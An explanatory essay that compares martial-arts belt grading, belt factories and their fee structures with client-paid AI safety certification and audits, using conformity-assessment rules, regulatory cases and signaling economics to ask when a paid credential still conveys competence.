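# Can a certificate bought from a paid examiner still show competence? Martial-arts belts and AI safety certification

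## What belts and AI safety certificates are meant to tell outsiders

A credential is a mark, such as a martial-arts belt, a certificate or an audit report, meant to show outsiders that its holder met a standard. People rely on credentials when they cannot judge the skill or product themselves. A parent looking for a karate teacher usually cannot tell good technique from bad, but can see a black belt. A hospital buying artificial intelligence (AI) software cannot watch the vendor build and test it, but can see a certificate on the vendor's website. Both rely on an examiner they did not choose, and in both trades the party being examined commonly pays the examiner.

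The black belt has had decades to become a public symbol. Jamie Clubb, a martial artist who has written a history of the trade's commercialisation, reports that people in the West came to take it as proof of a high-level fighter. AI has no mark that the public knows nearly as well, though the need for one is easy to see. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe that users, insurers, investors and policymakers are all affected by the most capable AI systems but have little ability to scrutinise them. More openness would only partly help, because companies have good reasons to keep many details confidential and the rest often takes an expert to interpret. Several of these writers work for organisations that assess AI companies, so they have some stake in the extra auditing they propose, but their description of the problem is hard to dispute.

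### Examiners, fees and mills

A certifier examines the candidate and issues the credential. In karate, the certifier is normally the student's school. For a company, it is an outside firm, usually not the body that wrote the standard. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, publishes many of the standards that companies advertise meeting, but it issues no certificates and forbids the use of its logo in connection with certification.

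In a client-pays arrangement, the party being examined chooses the certifier and pays it. A karate student who pays a grading fee on top of class fees is in such an arrangement, and so is a software company that collects quotes from several certifiers and hires one. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2011), a rulebook for certifiers that ISO issued jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission, acknowledges that a certifier lives on its clients' fees and calls this "a potential threat to impartiality". A newer edition has replaced that text, but ACCREDIA (2019), the Italian body that approves certifiers, repeated the point and gave as one example a certifier that works for a single client. The rulebook treats the fee as a hazard for the certifier to manage and does not treat paid certificates as worthless.

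Accreditation is approval of a certifier by a body that checks its competence and independence. UKAS, the United Kingdom's national accreditation service, has been developing accreditation for firms that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI. Accreditation is optional, and ISO advises that a certifier without it is not necessarily disreputable. IAF's *Self certification is not a real thing* (2017), published by what was then the international association for accreditation, calls certificates from unaccredited certifiers "of questionable value", though the association had an obvious interest in that answer. Still, a buyer who cannot judge an AI system can seldom judge the firm that examined it. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies in the British market for AI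 assurance, the business of measuring and vouching for AI systems, and described the quality of what they sell as unclear. Certificates of competence for people in that business already existed, but no UKAS-accredited organisation issued any of them.

The worst sellers in each trade skip the examination. A belt factory, also called a McDojo, is a martial-arts school that promotes students for fees and holds them to little or no standard. Clubb's most extreme example is a self-proclaimed ninja master whose customers could get black-belt certification just by buying his book. Clubb gives no count of such schools, so the example shows that they exist but not how common they are.

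A certification mill, the corporate equivalent, issues certificates or audit reports with little or no real examination. According to the FTC, the US consumer-protection regulator, a Washington firm called Tested Green sold environmental certificates for $189.95, or $549.95 for a "Pro" version. The firm advertised a set of questions about the applicant's green activities and, for Pro customers, a possible site visit. The FTC alleged that the firm did not require applicants to answer the questions, did not make Pro certificates conditional on a visit, and sent out its logo as soon as customers paid. Tested Green's owner also owned the two associations with official-sounding names that endorsed the scheme. The case ended in a settlement, and the final order that the FTC (2011) announced bars the firm from making misrepresentations when it sells anything.

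The endorsements are the most instructive part of the Tested Green case. A careful buyer who distrusted the logo might have looked for someone to vouch for the firm behind it, which is the job of accreditation. The buyer would have found endorsements from the same man who ran the firm, operating under another name.

### Skill, procedures and behaviour

A reader of any credential needs to know what the examiner assessed before asking whether the examiner was honest. The examiner may have assessed a person's skill, an organisation's procedures, or the behaviour of a product or system. ISO and IEC publish a separate standard for each kind of certifier because the work differs.

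ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2026) bases the certification of people on an assessment of competence followed by periodic reassessment. A karate belt also certifies a person, but it normally has no expiry date, and its holder may not have trained for twenty years.

For organisations, the rulebook in force is ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2015). It covers certificates for management systems, which are the policies, records and routines by which an organisation runs some part of its business. Such a certificate is supposed to show that the system meets the standard's requirements, that it can consistently achieve the organisation's "stated policy and objectives", and that the organisation has put it into effect. Because the organisation sets its own objectives, a company with modest aims can be certified if it reliably achieves them and meets the standard's requirements. Brundage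 and colleagues similarly argue that confirming an AI company's claim is worth little if the company claims only that it thought about safety before release.

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2012) covers the certification of products, processes and services. A certificate that a particular AI model behaves safely would fall under this standard, and it is probably what most buyers imagine when they see "AI" and "certified" together. The UK government left the certification of AI products out of the scope of its roadmap. It considered certifying the individuals who do assurance work, certifying the processes they use and accrediting their firms, and it chose to start with the individuals.

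Evidence that one of these objects is sound does not show that another is. Suppose a company has a written rule that a committee must review every model before release. The committee meets, keeps minutes and approves a model that then gives dangerous medical advice, because nobody on the committee thought to test for it. An auditor who examined the procedure could still have correctly found it in order. Conversely, a model may pass every test this month while the company has no routine for catching a fault in next month's update. An engineer or auditor with an excellent personal qualification may work in either company. Good procedures presumably make safe products more likely, but a certificate for the procedures does not show how much more likely.

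Brundage and colleagues call this kind of mistake an abstraction error, meaning that someone examines one part in isolation and takes it as sufficient evidence about the whole. They are mainly concerned with the opposite mistake, in which outsiders test a model and conclude that the company is safe. Such tests can miss weak protection against theft or a risky system that the company uses only internally.

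Belts can cause the same confusion. Clubb notes that some schools use belts to mark how long a student has been with the school, regardless of ability. Such a belt accurately records attendance, but an onlooker can mistake it for a record of skill even though nobody has lied. Belts also mean different things in different countries, and in Japan a student may well earn a black belt within a year. Accountants call the corresponding problem in their field the expectations gap, the difference between what the public believes an audit guarantees and what the auditor undertook to check. A credential can therefore mislead even when the examiner is strict and takes no fee.

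### Certificate, audit report and test result

People often use these three terms interchangeably, and they differ in how much an outsider can learn from them.

A test result is a measurement, such as a model refusing 97 of 100 harmful requests under stated conditions. Someone must still judge whether 97 is good enough and whether those requests resembled what real users will ask. An audit report sets out an examiner's conclusions and the grounds for them. Brundage and colleagues say it should cover the audit's scope, the level of confidence it supports, the reasoning, the conditions under which the conclusions hold and what the company ought to fix. Outsiders may see only a summary or a redacted version. A certificate is the shortest of the three, a statement that the certifier decided in the holder's favour. Companies blur these distinctions in advertising. Many software vendors display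 SOC 2 much as they would a certificate, but it is properly a report by a licensed US accounting firm on a company's data-security controls.

In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues divide an audit into stages, which include developing the method and rules, collecting evidence, and judging that evidence and writing the report. Test results come from the collecting stage, and any certificate comes after the judging. A lenient examiner could choose an easy method, collect little evidence or judge it generously, and the certificate would look the same in each case, but someone reading the full report would have at least some chance of noticing.

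Even an honest certificate has limits that its holder rarely mentions. According to the 2011 rulebook, any audit works by sampling and so cannot guarantee complete conformity. Credentials also go out of date, and an AI vendor's certificate is weaker than a belt in this respect, whoever pays for it. A fighter's skill fades over years, but AI companies constantly change their models and the surrounding software, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an assessment's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

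### Who pays and who loses

The two cases look alike at the point where money changes hands. They come apart further along.

| | Karate belt | AI vendor's certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The student or the student's parents | The vendor |
| Who examines | The student's own school, often the same teacher | A certifier that the vendor selected |
| Who relies on the result | The student, parents, future pupils | Business customers, investors, insurers, government agencies |
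| Who bears the loss if it is wrong | Mostly the student, and later any pupils | Customers, the people they serve, and bystanders |

If a student with an unearned black belt gets into a fight, the student is the one who gets hurt, so the person who paid for the examination also has the most to lose from a bad one. This gives students a reason to care about the examiner's standards, but it does not make them demand strict examiners, since many enjoy the promotion and never find out that it was unearned. An AI vendor can lose customers or lawsuits when its product fails, but much of the harm falls on other people. Stein and colleagues stress that the developers of advanced AI may severely harm third parties who never consented to the risk. Those people did not pay for the certificate and may not know that it exists. The 2011 rulebook lists five groups with an interest in certification: the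 certifier's clients, who are the only ones that pay it; the clients' customers; governments; non-governmental organisations; and the public.

The belt is worse in another respect, because a karate teacher who grades a student is also grading their own teaching. ISO/IEC list this kind of self-review as a threat to impartiality, and ACCREDIA reads the rules as forbidding certifiers, accredited or not, from offering any management-system consultancy. By that standard, almost every karate school, including the good ones, would fail as a certifier.

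A credential is informative if people who meet the standard are more likely to hold it than people who do not. This depends on the false-pass rate, the share of candidates below the standard who receive the credential anyway. If fifty of a hundred candidates meet the standard and the certifier passes all fifty, a false-pass rate of 10 per cent means that five of the others also pass, and about 91 per cent of the holders are competent. At a rate of 100 per cent, everyone passes and half the holders are competent, so an observer who already knows the mix of candidates learns nothing from the credential. The examination fee does not enter this calculation, so a school that gave everyone a free belt would make its belts as uninformative as a school that sold them to everyone.

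A fee can therefore do damage only by changing who passes, and whether it does probably depends on the terms attached to it. Learner drivers in many countries pay for their driving test, and many of them fail. They cannot choose a lenient examiner, and the examiner earns no more by passing them. Under client-pays, the candidate also picks the examiner and may hire a different one after a bad verdict. Stein and colleagues expect auditors to be lenient when the examined company selects them, because they hope to be selected again, and to compete on quality when a public body appoints them. They present this as an idealised picture drawn from earlier literature and did not measure it. Brundage and colleagues see a significant risk of "rubber stamping" where auditors compete for contracts from the companies they evaluate, but do not recommend any particular payment model because there is so little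 evidence on the alternatives.

The question is whether payment by the candidate raises the false-pass rate by itself, or only when combined with other conditions, such as the candidate being free to choose the examiner and nobody being there to catch a bad pass. If payment alone is enough, AI auditors need a different source of money. If the other conditions are also needed, vendors could keep paying as long as someone else chose the auditor or checked its work.

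## How a belt factory turns rank into income

Belt ranks began as a way to keep students interested. Jigoro Kano, a Japanese educator, founded judo in Tokyo in 1882 and called its first school the Kodokan. Older Japanese fighting schools had marked progress with scrolls, usually at three levels. The IJF, judo's international federation, quotes Kano in its history of the belt as explaining that the scrolls came too far apart to motivate students. He introduced numbered grades called dan for advanced students. Beginners at first had only three divisions, but these also proved too far apart, so he replaced them with a longer series called kyu.

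*Judo*, an academic handbook chapter by Callan, dates the first dan awards to 1883 and compares the system to the ranks in the board game Go. By 1886 the Kodokan's team wore black belts in a match against a rival school. A first dan did not yet mean mastery. Yoshiaki Yamashita, an early student, earned his in three months and later became the first person to reach tenth dan.

Clubb instead traces the belts to Japanese state schools and adds that swimmers often wore them. Martial History Team's *Martial Arts Ranks* (2020) argues that swimming borrowed from judo. The blog quotes a history of the Kodokan that dates its first black belts to between 1886 and 1889, while the earliest swimming grades the blog could document date from about 1902 and belonged to a programme that Kano ran. Its writers are enthusiasts, but they quote their sources at length and Callan's dates agree with theirs, so Clubb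 is probably wrong. An error here would not affect Clubb's account of how schools make money.

The Kodokan used few colours, mainly white, brown and black, with purple for young students. Gunji Koizumi, founder of the Budokwai judo club in London, introduced a longer sequence in 1926, and Mikinosuke Kawaishi took the idea to France in 1935. According to the International Judo Federation (IJF), the French syllabus gave each grade a list of techniques and a minimum period of practice, and students trained for their next exam from posters on the gym wall. The federation credits coloured belts with much of judo's success around the world. In 1990 the French added two-tone belts, so that a diligent child could earn one belt a year from the age of six and start preparing for the black belt in adolescence. Karate and the Korean martial arts had copied the system long before then.

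The recorded reasons for adding these grades all concern teaching, although most of the record comes from a federation that would benefit from a flattering history. But schools can also charge for a grade that motivates students.

The word McDojo came much later. Clubb derives it from "McJob", a word for soulless mass-market work that Douglas Coupland's novel *Generation X* made popular in 1991. The founder of Bullshido, a web forum that exposes dubious martial artists, told Clubb that the site opened in May 2002 as McDojo.com and changed its name within months, after hearing from McDonald's lawyers. People use the word loosely. In *McDojo defined*, an early forum thread, one participant objects to rank without skill and another to children's games and point-scoring contests. A third says that everybody believes their own school is the real thing. The complaint is older than the word. Another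 participant quotes the swordsman Miyamoto Musashi complaining about profiteering teachers in 1643.

### How income comes to depend on passing

A belt factory can start without fraud, because the teacher is normally both examiner and seller. Even in judo, the student's own teacher awards the kyu grades and considers attendance and behaviour as well as technique. The danger grows as the school relies more on income from promotions.

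The easiest way to hold more promotions is to add grades. Clubb mentions coloured tags on existing belts and a camouflage belt, which people often attribute to the American Taekwondo Association. Firms that sell management software to schools openly describe these steps as commercially useful. Le (2024), in *Boost Martial Arts Revenue with Belt Ranking and Gamification*, presents tests for belts, and for the small markers awarded between them, as ways to engage students, retain them and raise revenue. Wellyx's *How to Start an MMA Gym* calls taekwondo's ten grades below black belt "the business engine" and counts eight to ten tests per student in the first two or three years. This sales advice shows what vendors think owners want to hear, but owners may or may not follow it.

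Each test usually has its own fee. One reason, according to a participant in *Belt fees/Promotion fees*, a thread among instructors and students, is that the school keeps the whole exam fee, whereas many schools collect tuition through a billing company that takes a percentage.

Contracts commit the student for longer. Clubb describes annual agreements, the most expensive often sold under a title such as "Black Belt Programme". In Black Belt's *You mentioned that retention can be affected by student contracts* (2022), one adviser suggests that if encouragement fails with students who lose interest, the school should remind them that they must pay whether or not they attend. Under such a contract, the school sells classes and can still fail the student. If the contract guarantees the belt, the school has sold a pass before holding the exam. Danziger (2000), in *Tiger Schulmann Settlement*,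 recalls two schools in the Chicago area that offered black belts for a set price of some thousands of dollars. A participant in *Writing an article on martial arts school scams* has heard of guaranteed belts but never attended a school that sold them. When every buyer gets the belt, able or not, economists call the result a pooling outcome.

Even without a guarantee, a school can lose money by failing a student, mostly in tuition rather than exam fees. FangPwnsAll7 (2012), in *Belt tests...too often*, described a Philadelphia school teaching tang soo do, a Korean martial art, that charged $30 for most tests and $1,260 a year for classes. If a student fails, feels humiliated and quits, the school loses $1,260 in tuition over the next year, 42 times the test fee. An owner who never thinks about the $30 could still grade generously for fear of losing the student. FangPwnsAll7 reported that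 white belts there never failed, though a few students above green belt did.

The terms of the fee can give a teacher a reason to pass students or to fail them. One participant in *Belt fees/Promotion fees* had seen schools charge $500 for a black-belt test and refund it to anyone who failed, so the teacher earned the fee only if the student passed. At the participant's own school, the fee was non-refundable regardless of the result. Another participant repeated a former teacher's story of an organisation that failed every first-time black-belt candidate, kept the $200 fee and charged again six to twelve months later. Its head said this tested character. The organisation shrank from almost 2,000 students to about thirty, though the story does not establish that the fees drove them away. A strict-looking exam can therefore make as much money as a lenient one, and its results would be just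 as poor a measure of skill.

The lenient version suits children well. According to Clubb, they make up most of the students in commercial schools, and parents will spend on a child what they would not spend on themselves. A ten-year wait won't motivate a seven-year-old, so schools created the junior black belt. In judo, students customarily don't get the ordinary black belt before 15 or 16. Clubb, in *The Complete History of McDojos (pt. 2)*, accepts a junior version if it stays separate from the adult grade and its holder takes a new exam on reaching adulthood. Without that exam, the school has given out an adult credential for a child's performance.

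Finally, a belt factory produces teachers. Clubb describes courses, some a day long, that qualify people to teach classes mixing martial arts with aerobics, and seminars that award instructor grades without a formal exam. Go Kan Ryu, a karate franchise founded in Australia, gave promising students a black belt with a white stripe so that they could run classes. Former members said some instructors had been complete beginners about three months earlier. A new pupil is unlikely to know what the stripe means.

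Some of these instructors can then open their own schools or branches. Clubb likens the seminar trade to a pyramid scheme, in which each buyer expects to go home and sell the same course. The standard can fall without anyone deciding to lower it, because a teacher who passed an easy exam may believe it was a normal one and give the same exam to the next class.

### One student's bill

FangPwnsAll7 posted the school's full price list, and another forum member worked out what a black belt would cost. The sum is correct if training takes four years, as the instructor said, and the student passes every test.

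| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Four years of classes at $1,260 | $5,040 |
| White belt | $60 |
| Eleven tests at $30 | $330 |
| Two lapels at $15 | $30 |
| Black-belt exam | $400 |
| Total | $5,860 |

The charges for rank come to $820, or 14 per cent of the total. Tuition supplies the rest.

The four-year figure is doubtful, because the waiting times on the same list add up to 57 months, which would raise tuition to $5,985 and the whole bill to $6,805. The youngest black belt FangPwnsAll7 had seen at the school was five years old, and a child that age who served every waiting period would have had to start by about fifteen months old. Either the school waived its waiting periods for children or FangPwnsAll7 misjudged the child's age.

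Suppose the school adds two belts, each with a $30 test. If it fits them into the existing 57 months, a student who earns every belt pays $60 more, less than 1 per cent of the bill. If each new belt also adds a three-month wait, the student pays another $630 for six more months of classes, more than ten times the price of the two tests. The total increase is then $690, or about 10 per cent.

Extra belts bring in more test fees when they come early, because few students reach the later ones. If ten of a hundred beginners last until the final coloured belt, two extra tests near the start could bring in up to $6,000, and two near the end only $600. Clubb likewise cites cynics who observe that schools make most of their profit from the coloured belts because so few students reach black. An early belt may also persuade a wavering student to stay, and two more months of classes are worth $210,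 as much as seven tests. The vendor of Zipper's *Martial Arts Academy*, an online calculator for school owners, calls belt progression "the retention engine", although testing accounts for only $120 of the $1,980 that a student pays in a year in the calculator's example figures.

Counting only test fees therefore underestimates the income from belts. The price of a test is also a poor guide to its standard. UTTO's *Belt Testing*, the exam guide of a University of Toronto taekwondo club, lists $30 for a colour-belt test, the same figure as in Philadelphia, though presumably in Canadian dollars. A first-dan test starts at $250, and each further dan adds $50. The club attributes the higher price to the extra testing and to registration with the Kukkiwon, taekwondo's world headquarters in Seoul.

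The club differs from the Philadelphia school in other ways. The master of an outside school conducts its tests once a semester. Students perform kicks and set patterns, spar, and break boards, and a black belt requires breaking eight. If a board does not break, they may try again without penalty. The guide's account of the day ends with each student collecting the next belt, and does not describe what happens to someone who fails.

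That omission is not necessarily suspicious, because everyone can pass a demanding test if the teacher lets only students who are ready take it. One person who replied to FangPwnsAll7 belonged to a club in Wales that held tests every three months, and said his wife had waited ten months before the teacher thought she was ready.

### The case for charging

Tim Hartman, who heads an organisation for the Filipino art of Modern Arnis, defends exam fees in WMArnis' *Are belts in martial arts just a money grab?*. He accepts that some schools depend on belt sales for income but objects to treating every fee as proof of this. Basic coloured belts now cost a school $10 or more each. For fifty students who each test three or four times a year, belts would cost $1,500 to $2,000 a year, and tuition already has to cover rent, insurance and equipment. By Hartman's figures, schools that include everything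 in tuition may charge $400 a month or more, compared with a national average closer to $160.

These numbers justify a fee of $10, or perhaps $30. They are a weaker justification for a $400 exam, or for the $30 stripe of tape in the Philadelphia price list, which another forum member mocked. Larger fees may cover larger costs. A member who defended the Philadelphia school suggested that the $400 might pay for an outside examiner's travel, registration with a governing body and materials for breaking. Wellyx puts the fee for a first dan through the Kukkiwon at roughly $120, which would account for a good part of what the Toronto club charges. A fee that only covers costs gives the school little reason to pass anyone. Profit could tempt a teacher to pass students, but a price list does not show how much of a fee is profit.

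Hartman adds that a share of each fee supports the organisation's headquarters, which publicises its schools and has paid for expansion abroad. The money may be well spent, but the headquarters is also best placed to notice when a school promotes students too freely, and it earns more when that school holds more tests.

An instructor in *Belt fees/Promotion fees* points out that a student who pays $70 a month plus one $60 test fee a year could instead pay $75 a month in tuition for the same total. Folding the fee into tuition slightly changes the teacher's incentives, because no payment then depends on holding a test. Another participant prefers this arrangement for that reason, and notes that separate fees can also lead students who are short of money to skip exams they would pass. Under either arrangement, the teacher still has reason to fear losing a discouraged student.

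Extra grades can be defended on Kano's grounds. Frequent, attainable steps keep people practising, and a syllabus that sets out each step helps beginners know what to work on. The belt also helps a training partner judge how hard to throw. These benefits remain even when a school profits from the grades, provided that students must learn something to earn each one.

Many customers are paying for something other than proof that they can fight. *The Effect of Modern Marketing on Martial Arts and Traditional Martial Arts*, a paper by a professional instructor, gives enjoyment, exercise and competition as the usual reasons for training. In *Mixed Martial Arts As a Way of Life*, Minosky and Dumoulin (2022) interviewed ten adults who had a black belt or were close to one. Nine described benefits to their mental health, nine spoke of personal growth, and six mentioned being able to defend themselves.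 Four of the seven black belts had wanted the rank from the start or came to want it as they trained. The other three said they had cared more about skill, though the belt came to mean something to them too. The researchers found the ten through personal contacts, and most trained in Brazilian jiu-jitsu, where a black belt often takes ten years, so their answers are a poor guide to what the parents of a six-year-old want. They do show that even devoted students want several things besides a credential.

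A participant in *McDojo defined* had trained at a tang soo do school that he considered a McDojo. He enjoyed it as a workout, and its students won competitions. A customer like him has lost nothing, and neither has a parent who pays for discipline and gets a more disciplined child, even if the belt is no evidence of skill. The belt becomes a problem when someone relies on it as that evidence, such as a student who feels safe walking home because of it or a stranger who uses it to choose a teacher.

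### How much anyone has measured

Most of what people know about belt factories comes from forums and from martial artists writing about their rivals. FangPwnsAll7's price list is more useful than most of this because readers can check the arithmetic, but it describes one school in 2012. People who post in threads about McDojos presumably have a grievance or a school to defend.

Zen Planner, a software company that surveys hundreds of school owners a year, found in its *Martial Arts Benchmark Report Retrospective* that 54 per cent of leading schools tested every one to two months and another 33 per cent every three to four. The schedule that worried FangPwnsAll7, a test every three months, was slower than that of most of these schools. Frequent testing appears to be normal in the trade, so it is a poor way to identify a belt factory. A school that tests monthly may simply let each student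 test when ready.

US tax data on sole proprietors don't show what share of martial-arts schools' income comes from exams, or whether schools that depend more on exams fail fewer students. Gymdesk's *How Much Do Martial Arts School Owners Make?* found no separate category for these schools, because the tax authority counts them together with piano teachers and tutors.

It is therefore unknown how many schools give in to the incentive to pass paying students. To measure the false-pass rate, examiners would have to re-test a sample of belt holders from schools with different fees, without knowing where they had trained. None of these sources reports such an experiment.

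## When a paid credential separates the able from the unable

In the 1970s, economists writing about used cars and job applicants worked out what must be true for a paid credential to be useful to an observer. Their models also fit belts and audits with little change.

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, describes a market where sellers know more than buyers. Someone who has driven a car for a year knows whether it is a lemon (a bad car), but a stranger does not. Good and bad cars therefore sell at the same price, which depends on the average quality of the cars on offer. Owners of good cars find that price too low and keep them, which lowers the average quality and then the price.

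In Akerlof's numerical example, this destroys the whole market. Quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. Owners value a car at its quality, and buyers value it at one and a half times its quality, so every sale would benefit both sides. But at a price of 1, only owners of cars below 1 will sell. Those cars have an average quality of 0.5, so buyers will pay at most 0.75. A lower price drives out more of the better cars, and no cars are sold at any price.

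Parents who cannot tell good karate teaching from bad are in the buyer's position, and they may pay a strict teacher only the price of an average class. Akerlof's remedies include guarantees, brand names, licences and diplomas. A diploma helps only if people trust the school that issued it. Akerlof observes that students of slum schools have worse economic chances because the schools are unreliable, and this must include the talented ones.

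### Why the credential must cost the unable more

An employer cannot observe applicants' productivity before hiring, but can see their education, which they choose to acquire. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) argued that education distinguishes applicants only if it is a greater burden for the less productive ones, counting time and unpleasantness as well as money. If the burden were the same for everyone, everyone would make the same choice and employers would learn nothing from it.

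In Spence's example, some workers produce 1 unit and others produce 2. An amount of education y costs the less productive workers y and the more productive workers y/2. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone who has reached a required level of education and 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers will not reach that level if it is above 1, because doing so would cost them more than the extra pay. The more productive workers will reach it if it is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore produces a separating outcome, in which only the able workers get the credential, so it identifies them. Employers who trust the credential then find they were right each time they hire.

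Education in this example teaches nothing useful and identifies productive people only because they find it easier. A karate syllabus full of obsolete techniques could in principle do the same. A requirement of 1.9 sorts people no better than one of 1.1 and wastes more of their effort. In *Signaling Design*, Camboni, Niu and colleagues added profit-seeking schools to Spence's model and found that competition made the schools' signals more informative but also increased wasted effort.

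With a fee added, a belt separates students when

*able student's effort cost + fee ≤ value of the belt ≤ unable student's effort cost + fee.*

The left half makes the belt worth getting for an able student, and the right half keeps unable students away.

### The same belt at two standards

Suppose a school has 100 students, of whom 30 are able. Being seen as able is worth $1,000 to a student, perhaps in teaching work or respect, and being seen as unable is worth nothing. The school charges $100 for a belt. Meeting its strict standard takes effort equivalent to $400 for an able student and $1,200 for an unable one. For its lax standard, the figures are $40 and $120.

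| | Strict standard | Lax standard |
|---|---|---|
| Able student's effort and fee | $500 | $140 |
| Unable student's effort and fee | $1,300 | $220 |
| Value of the belt | $1,000 | $300 |
| Students who buy | 30 | 100 |
| School's fee income | $3,000 | $10,000 |

At the strict standard, an unable student would pay $1,300 for a belt worth $1,000, so only the 30 able students buy. At the lax standard, an unable student could at first get the $1,000 belt for $220, so all 70 unable students would want one. Once everyone holds the belt, an onlooker can infer only a 30 per cent chance that a holder is able, so the belt is worth $300. That is still more than $220, so nobody drops out. The lax standard therefore produces the same pooling outcome as guaranteed belts, even though the school guarantees nothing.

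The unable still spend three times as much effort as the able at the lax standard. Spence notes that such a difference is necessary but not sufficient, and the example shows that it must also be large compared with what the belt is worth. A school also can't raise its standard indefinitely. If the belt took $1,000 of effort from an able student, the effort and the fee would total $1,100 and nobody would buy it.

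The lax case relies on the assumption that onlookers take anyone without a belt to be unable. If they instead treated such a person as an average student, worth $300, a belt that everybody held would add nothing to its holder's standing, and nobody would pay for it. The assumption seems reasonable for someone who has trained for years beside classmates who all have belts, or for a software vendor whose competitors all display a certificate. It is much less reasonable where most good candidates have never heard of the credential.

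Under that assumption, lax belts leave all 100 students worse off, but no student can gain by refusing to buy one. If the school had never introduced belts, onlookers would have valued every student at $300. With lax belts, the able keep $160 after their costs and the unable keep $80, while any student who refused to buy would get nothing. Spence found that a job requirement can likewise persist in hiring although it conveys no information, even if it costs everyone the same.

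*Informative Certification* (Celik and Strausz, 2026) analyzes a case with no examination. A certifier with no rivals sells the same certificate for good and bad products, and buyers assume that a seller without one has the worst possible product. Every seller whose product might be good therefore buys the certificate, and the certifier can set its price high enough to take all the sellers' profit. The buyers' assumption is correct, because only a seller certain of having a bad product goes without a certificate.

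Buyers' suspicion of uncertified sellers does some good when the certifier really tests. Stahl and Strausz (2017), in *Certification and Market Transparency*, argue that certification makes a market more transparent when sellers buy it than when buyers do, because seller-bought certification is informative even when nobody uses it. A seller who could have paid for a test and chose not to gives buyers a reason to doubt them. This is a reason to let the vendor pay, provided that a bad vendor would expect to fail.

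### A market in which effort became cheap

The effort needed to apply for work has fallen sharply in this way on Freelancer.com, a website where employers hire people for short jobs. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied applications for coding work there. Before AI writing tools were common, tailoring an application took time, and applicants who made the effort were more likely to complete the job. Employers valued a one-standard-deviation increase in tailoring as much as a $26 lower bid, where bids ranged from $30 to $250. After the tools spread, employers would pay much less for tailoring, and it no longer predicted whether the person hired would finish the job.

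To separate this effect from anything else AI did to coding work, Galdin and Silbert then simulated the older market with uninformative applications. In the simulation, employers hired the ablest fifth of applicants 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often. Both figures come from a model, but the change in employers' behaviour was observed in the data.

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025), which also uses data from Freelancer, found that employers gave less weight to cover letters but found no evidence of an effect on overall matching rates or wages. The study covers only six months, and employers on the site could turn to other evidence about applicants. Its findings also differ less from the simulation than they seem to, because hiring in the simulation fell by only 1.5 per cent and average wages by 5 per cent, and a market can fill nearly as many jobs as before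 with less able people.

### The chance that a holder is able

Real examiners make mistakes in both directions, failing some able candidates and passing some unable ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance that a particular holder is able:

*chance that a holder is able = (a × p) ÷ (a × p + (1 − a) × f)*

Here *a* is the share of candidates who are able, *p* is the share of able candidates who pass, and *f* is the false-pass rate, the share of unable candidates who pass. Suppose 300 of 1,000 candidates are able, and 90 per cent of them, or 270, pass. If the false-pass rate is 5 per cent, 35 of the 700 unable candidates also pass, so 270 of the 305 belt holders, about 89 per cent, are able. If the rate is 80 per cent, 560 unable candidates pass, and only about 33 per cent of holders are able, which is little more than the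 30 per cent among all candidates.

The share of certificate holders who are able also depends on the mix of candidates. If only 50 of 1,000 candidates are able, the strict exam passes 45 of them and 47 or 48 of the others. Slightly fewer than half the holders are then able, even though the examiner is as careful as before.

A certifier's failure rate is a poor substitute for these figures. In the lax case above, 17 per cent of candidates fail, and a school could advertise that as proof of rigour. TRUSTe (2006), which certified websites' privacy practices, defended its seal in a similar way, reporting that on average 12 per cent of applicants did not earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes before certification.

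TRUSTe was replying to Benjamin Edelman, a researcher who had compared its seals with safety ratings from SiteAdvisor, a separate service. In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Edelman examined more than 500,000 leading websites and found that 5.4 per cent of the certified ones were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 per cent of the rest. If those ratings are right, the seal was misleading, because untrustworthy sites were more likely than trustworthy ones to hold it. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, he blames lax checking, which allowed untrustworthy sites to seek certification and get it.

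The belt example cannot produce this result, because it assumes that a belt is worth the same to everyone. An unknown, dishonest shop probably gains more from a seal than an honest one with a good name, so when the check is easy to pass, the dishonest shop is more eager to buy one. Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, and a site can follow its privacy policy while being unsafe in some other way, so the comparison does not prove that TRUSTe misapplied its own rules. It still provides a rare independent check of seal holders, which is missing for belts.

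### What a fee can sort

The separating condition requires the fee to lie between the belt's value minus the unable student's effort cost and its value minus the able student's. The width of that range is the difference between the two effort costs. At the strict standard the difference is $800, and any fee from zero to $600 works. If effort cost everyone the same, the range would shrink to a single fee at which all students were indifferent, and any fee high enough to deter the unable would also deter the able. An equal fee can therefore separate students only if their effort costs already differ.

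A fee can sometimes separate able from unable students even when their other costs differ only slightly. At the lax standard, a fee between $880 and $960 would restore separation. With a $900 fee, a belt worth $1,000 would cost an able student $940 in total and an unable student $1,020. The school would also earn $27,000 from its 30 buyers, so the rise from $3,000 to $10,000 in the earlier comparison depends on holding the fee at $100. Such a high fee is unreliable, though, because the school must judge the belt's value to within $80, and an unable student who values the belt a little more than the others do will buy it.

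A fee separates able from unable candidates more reliably if they pay before the exam and may fail it. Ignoring effort, a candidate gains by applying when the chance of passing multiplied by the belt's value exceeds the fee. If the fee is $100, an unable candidate with a 5 per cent chance gains only if the belt is worth more than $2,000, while a candidate with an 80 per cent chance gains if it is worth more than $125. Strict marking thus keeps weak candidates from applying as well as failing those who do, and the 89 per cent in the earlier calculation would rise if they did not apply. *An Application Game with Fees and Time Costs* applies the idea to journals, where a submission fee or a delay can ensure that only authors with a good enough chance of acceptance submit.

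The fee deters weak candidates only if they know roughly how good they are, and a student who has been promoted too easily may not. It also doesn't deter them if the school refunds anyone who fails, as some schools did with a $500 black-belt test, because a weak candidate then risks only the effort.

A fee can also separate good sellers from bad ones when all of them expect to pass, if only the good ones expect to earn it back. A vendor whose software works can recover the fee over years of renewals, while one whose customers will leave within months has less time to do so, unless one large sale covers it.

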